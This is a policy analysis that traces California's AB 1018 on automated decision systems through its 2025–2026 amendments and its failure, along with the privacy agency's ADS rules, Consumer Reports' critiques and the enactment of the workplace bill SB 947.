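The Senate narrowed the bill again on 5 September. The most far-reaching change excluded generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, unless someone intended or advertised them for consequential decisions. A landlord who asked a general chatbot to rank applications might have escaped all the bill's duties. The text did not specify whose intention counted, so a prosecutor could have argued that the landlord's was enough. CR's coalition had objected to a similar weakness in the first text of AB 2930.

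Under another amendment, employers would not have to send job applicants an explanation after a program sorted their résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", roughly the requirements a job really has. The employer would be the first to judge whether its criteria met that test, and rejected applicants would not get the explanation that could reveal a mistake.

Some of the other changes were easier to defend:

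- The definition of an ADS now excluded spreadsheets, which dealt with the Water Board's complaint.
- The bill exempted systems used solely for advertising, payment fraud, physical security or military purposes.
- If a correction changed the outcome, the deployer had to reverse the decision only "if feasible". This helps a landlord who has already let the apartment to someone else, although the duty to put right a successful appeal had no such limit.
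- Developers could give deployers a summary of their test results instead of the results themselves, and no longer had to document what they had done to reduce unanticipated disparities.
- Courts could consider the seriousness of a violation and the defendant's wealth when setting a penalty.

The bill had won every vote so far. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded 50 to 16 on the Assembly floor on 2 June, 11 to 2 in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 15 July and 5 to 2 in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 29 August. But the concessions had not reduced the opposition. By 8 September the list of opponents was longer than in July and included the Judicial Council, Los Angeles County and the California Bankers Association. CR was still listed as a supporter, but the printed argument in support came from the April letter, so it does not show what CR thought of the narrower text.

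The full Senate did not vote on AB 1018 in 2025. The bill went to the inactive file on 13 September. It still had many opponents, so it may have lacked the votes to pass, or negotiations may have been unfinished. AB 1018 became a two-year bill, so Bauer-Kahan could bring it back in 2026.

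## The privacy agency's rules and the end of AB 1018, 2025 to 2026

While AB 1018 moved through the legislature in 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency was finishing its own rules on automated decisions. California's consumer privacy law already directed the agency to write rules giving people the right to get information about businesses' automated decisions and to opt out of them. This includes profiling, or automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work. The agency also had to require risk assessments when data processing poses a significant risk to privacy or security. The law applies only to businesses, so the agency could not regulate courts and public bodies as AB 1018 would have.

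### From the first draft to the final rules

Consumer Reports (CR) was enthusiastic at first. The agency's board discussed an early draft on 8 December 2023, and CR's *What to Know about California's Proposed Rules for Automated Decision-making Tech* called it "a huge step forward for consumers". The draft would have let people opt out of automated tools in decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and the justice system, and out of profiling in public places such as malls and hospitals. A business that denied someone an important good or service would have had to tell them and make information about the tool available. CR particularly liked that the draft also covered software that only makes recommendations, because people can end up rubber-stamping them. It also predicted that, unlike many bills, "these rules are actually going to happen". The agency did adopt rules, but narrowed them considerably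 first.

The agency made its biggest cuts in a May 2025 draft. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, dated 30 May, objected most strongly to the new definition of the technology, which left out many tools that only make recommendations. For example, an employer might use software to pick the best candidates from thousands of résumés and have a manager make the final choice. The April draft might have covered that employer, but the May draft probably would not if the manager did at least some reviewing. CR concluded that fewer Californians would learn how companies use their personal data in important decisions.

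CR argued that a human reviewer is a poor substitute for telling people because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system even when it seems to be malfunctioning, and because companies gain from fast reviews. Besides the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna, CR cited a second ProPublica investigation, which found that the insurer tracked its medical directors' productivity on a dashboard and that at least one doctor was warned she would be fired if she did not work faster. The Cigna case shows that a legal requirement for human review can fail badly, but not how often reviewers elsewhere do the job properly.

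CR had several other complaints about the May draft:

- Businesses that profile people by physical or biological traits would no longer have to check that the system works and does not discriminate. Journalists had found that scores from the hiring software Retorio changed when an applicant added glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background.
- Businesses could withhold trade secrets from their notices and explanations. CR replied that the notice had to cover only how the system processes personal information, which categories of information affect the output and what type of output it produces. Any large company would ask a vendor the same questions before buying.
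- A business would no longer have to remind people, within 15 business days of an adverse decision, that they could ask for more information. In a CR survey from September 2024, 54 per cent of respondents did not know whether their state had a law on companies' use of personal data.
- A ban on processing data when the risks outweigh the benefits became merely the "goal" of a risk assessment. CR wanted the ban back, along with a power for the agency to hold a hearing and order a business to stop.

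The Retorio example supports the first complaint better than it supports CR's case for notices. A notice might have told applicants that software would analyse their video, but they could hardly have guessed that the furniture would affect the result. Someone had to run the same interview twice to find that out, and the agency had removed that kind of check.

CR did welcome two changes. Businesses would have to tell people how they would make the decision if someone opted out, a disclosure CR had requested in February. They would also have to disclose a decision's outcome to anyone who asked for information about it.

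Business groups called earlier drafts of the privacy agency's rules too broad and too expensive, and in April 2025 Newsom wrote to the agency warning of unintended consequences and substantial costs. Some legislators thought the agency was exceeding its authority, but CR answered that the rules were well within it. The privacy law explicitly mentions automated decisions and profiling, which supports CR's position, but it leaves the agency to decide how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules.

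The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They must give notice before using the technology, let people opt out, subject to exceptions, and explain a decision to anyone who asks. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person understands the technology's output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. They also leave out insurance, which the early draft had covered.

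A tenant whose landlord only glances at a score before rejecting her may still have a claim under the rules, because a glance does not count as a review. But she would have to find out how the landlord used the score, and a landlord who thinks the rules do not apply will not send her a notice. AB 1018 would have avoided this problem by covering any automated decision system used to help make the decision.

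### AB 1018 returns

Bauer-Kahan held AB 1018 over in September 2025. The stated reason was to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to CalMatters (2025). The Senate took the bill off the inactive file on 21 August 2026, ten days before the end of the session, and amended it that day and again on 28 August. The table compares both amended versions with the last text of 2025.

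| | 5 September 2025 | 21 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's impact assessment | Every year | None | None |
| Independent audits | For developers, from 2030 | None | None |
| Categories of decision | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Notice before the decision | Names the system and describes its data, key factors and output | Describes the use of an ADS, the characteristics it measures and the person's rights | Discloses the use of an ADS and how to ask for more |
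| Explanation afterwards | Full, within 5 days of any decision | Full, within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Brief, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, with details on request |
| Correction and appeal | After any decision | After an adverse outcome | After an adverse outcome, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Who could sue | Attorney general, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner and some local attorneys | The same | Attorney general only |
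| Time to fix a violation | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | 60 days, until 2030 |

The most important loss was the testing requirement. Testing had been the first argument for the bill in the letter CR signed in April 2025, and it was the only part of the bill that could reveal a pattern across many people. The 2026 text required developers to give deployers instructions, any technical information they needed to comply, and a description of whether they could adjust the model with new data. It did not require anyone to check whether the system was accurate or treated groups differently. The maker of the hospital algorithm that predicted spending could have met all these duties without discovering its mistake.

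AB 1018 still listed health care among its consequential decisions, but the amendments exempted organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from almost every duty except giving notice before a decision. The exemption did not apply to decisions about jobs or a patient's eligibility for financial assistance. HIPAA covers health insurers as well as hospitals, so AB 1018 would have given patients no right to an explanation or appeal when an insurer used software to refuse payment for treatment.

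The August amendments removed utilities, criminal justice, legal services, elections, adoption and internet access from the list of decisions the bill covered. They also removed state agencies from the bill but left in local ones. Some of these changes answered serious objections, especially the courts' fear of losing the tools judges use when deciding on pretrial release.

Limiting explanations and appeals to adverse outcomes, defined as a denial, a reduction or materially worse terms, was also reasonable. Someone who gets an apartment on the usual terms has little need to appeal. Worse terms are harder to detect, though. A tenant asked for a larger deposit may not know what the landlord asked of similar tenants, and the landlord would have been the first to judge whether the difference was material.

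The 28 August text changed which information people would receive automatically and which they would have to request. The notice before a decision could be a general statement on the deployer's website. After an adverse outcome, the deployer would have to describe the decision and the ADS's role in it. People would have to request details of which characteristics the system measured, where the data came from or which factors mattered most, and the deployer would then have 30 business days to answer.

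Gedye and colleagues had criticised this arrangement in the privacy agency's rules. CR told the agency that many people would not take the extra step even when it could help them, and that businesses should send the information automatically.

AB 1018 had another flaw. Information about the right to correct data or appeal was among the details a person had to request. The bill gave people 30 business days to use those rights but did not specify when the period began. If it began with the decision, it could end before the deployer had to supply the details. Even if it began with the first explanation, someone who asked for the details immediately might not receive them until the last day.

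Only the attorney general could enforce this version of the bill, so enforcement depended on one office's budget, and the bill provided no money for it. In its 2025 paper, CR had asked for private lawsuits or "well-funded enforcement", and this version guaranteed neither.

The 60-day cure period was also longer than the 45 days that CR and its allies had opposed in AB 2930. The attorney general had to offer it whenever a cure seemed possible, unless the company had broken the law knowingly. A second exception, for repeat violations, mentioned only developers, so a deployer with an earlier violation might have been entitled to another warning. The maximum penalty remained $25,000 per violation.

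For the rental applicant, the notice might have been a line on the landlord's website that did not name the screening program. After the rejection, she could have waited 30 days for a short explanation, another 30 business days for the details, and then up to 30 business days plus 30 days for the landlord to review her objection and correct the decision. The process could have taken nearly five months even if she replied immediately each time. A landlord with 25 or fewer employees would have had to give her the notice and the explanation, but not a chance to correct the data or appeal. She would still have learned that software had scored her, which the privacy agency's rules do not guarantee when a person makes the final decision.

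### Why opponents still objected

The Orange County Business Council acknowledged the improvements of 21 August but still opposed the bill. Its *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) argued that the bill still created a separate Californian system of compliance and liability on top of existing privacy, employment and consumer law. The council feared that legal uncertainty would discourage small and midsize businesses from adopting AI, and that companies would face different rules in each state. The amendments four days later partly addressed the concern about small businesses, but no state bill could have resolved the concern about differences between states.

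The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the cost of the remaining duties. Businesses would have to identify their systems, work out which decisions the bill covered, send notices, handle corrections and appeals, and train staff. Those costs were real, and the new version did little to reduce them for a company with more than 25 employees. The group also complained that the bill did not define "natural person", but this objection is weak because that is the ordinary legal term for a human being as distinct from a company.

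Senators had poor information about the cost of the final version. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' analysis of 30 August reprinted estimates from 2025 that included opt-outs, audits and state agencies' expenses, none of which remained in the bill. It listed more than 80 opponents. Since the previous week's analysis, the California Bankers Association, the payments company Fiserv and California Life Sciences had dropped off the list, and Contra Costa and Ventura counties, the state's Department of Insurance and an association of independent colleges had joined it. SEIU California was still a supporter but no longer a sponsor, a change the analysis does not explain.

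CR was also listed as a supporter on both 22 and 30 August. As in 2025, the argument printed with the list was the old coalition letter, so it does not show what CR thought of the new text. In it, the coalition praised the bill for making companies test for discrimination, which the bill no longer did. The lists may also not have been updated after the amendments. For example, the Judicial Council was still listed as an opponent, even though the bill no longer covered criminal justice decisions.

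### The last day of the session

The last action in AB 1018's official history came on 30 August, when the Senate gave the bill its second reading and put it in line for a floor vote. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote. Because the bill had been amended on 28 August, the only day left for a vote was 31 August, the last day of the session. The Senate would have had to pass the bill that day, and the Assembly would then have had to concur.

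AB 1018 missed the end-of-session deadline in the Senate and is dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)*. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) has no entry for the bill on 31 August or 1 September.

The official record does not include a reason why the bill did not pass. It may have lacked the votes, or its supporters may have run out of time after amending it so late. The Senate was still passing other bills by Bauer-Kahan that day, including AB 2047, which concerned technology to block the 3D printing of guns. In 2024 a senator moved AB 2930 to the inactive file in the final minutes, but the record shows no such move for AB 1018 in 2026.

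### The workplace law that passed

A narrower bill on automated decisions, SB 947 by Senator Jerry McNerney, did become law. It followed SB 7, the workplace bill Newsom had vetoed in 2025. The Senate gave SB 947 final approval by 28 to 10 on 31 August (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026), and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

Unions had campaigned hard for it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that national and state labour leaders had pressed Newsom in February to accept more regulation of AI, and later told him that his decisions on eight AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign. He signed only some of them. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) counted SB 947 among the year's victories for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had opposed AB 2930 in 2024.

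The law bars employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire someone. No other US state had such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on an ADS, a person must corroborate the output. The employer must also tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision and, if the worker asks, describe the data behind it. Employers may not retaliate against workers who use these rights, or use an ADS to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

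In one respect this is stricter than AB 1018, which never prohibited a company from leaving a decision entirely to software. But the notice is much more limited, since it comes after the decision and only when the employer relied primarily on the system. That may have helped SB 947 with Newsom, who had objected to the notices in SB 7. However, an employer who treats a software score as one factor among several may not have to notify the worker.

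The rules on discipline and firing do not help job applicants whom a program rejects, and the law does not cover tenants, borrowers or patients. It does resemble the separate legislation for existing workers that CR and its allies had requested in an April 2024 letter about AB 2930. That letter predates SB 7 and SB 947, so it does not show what CR thought of either bill.
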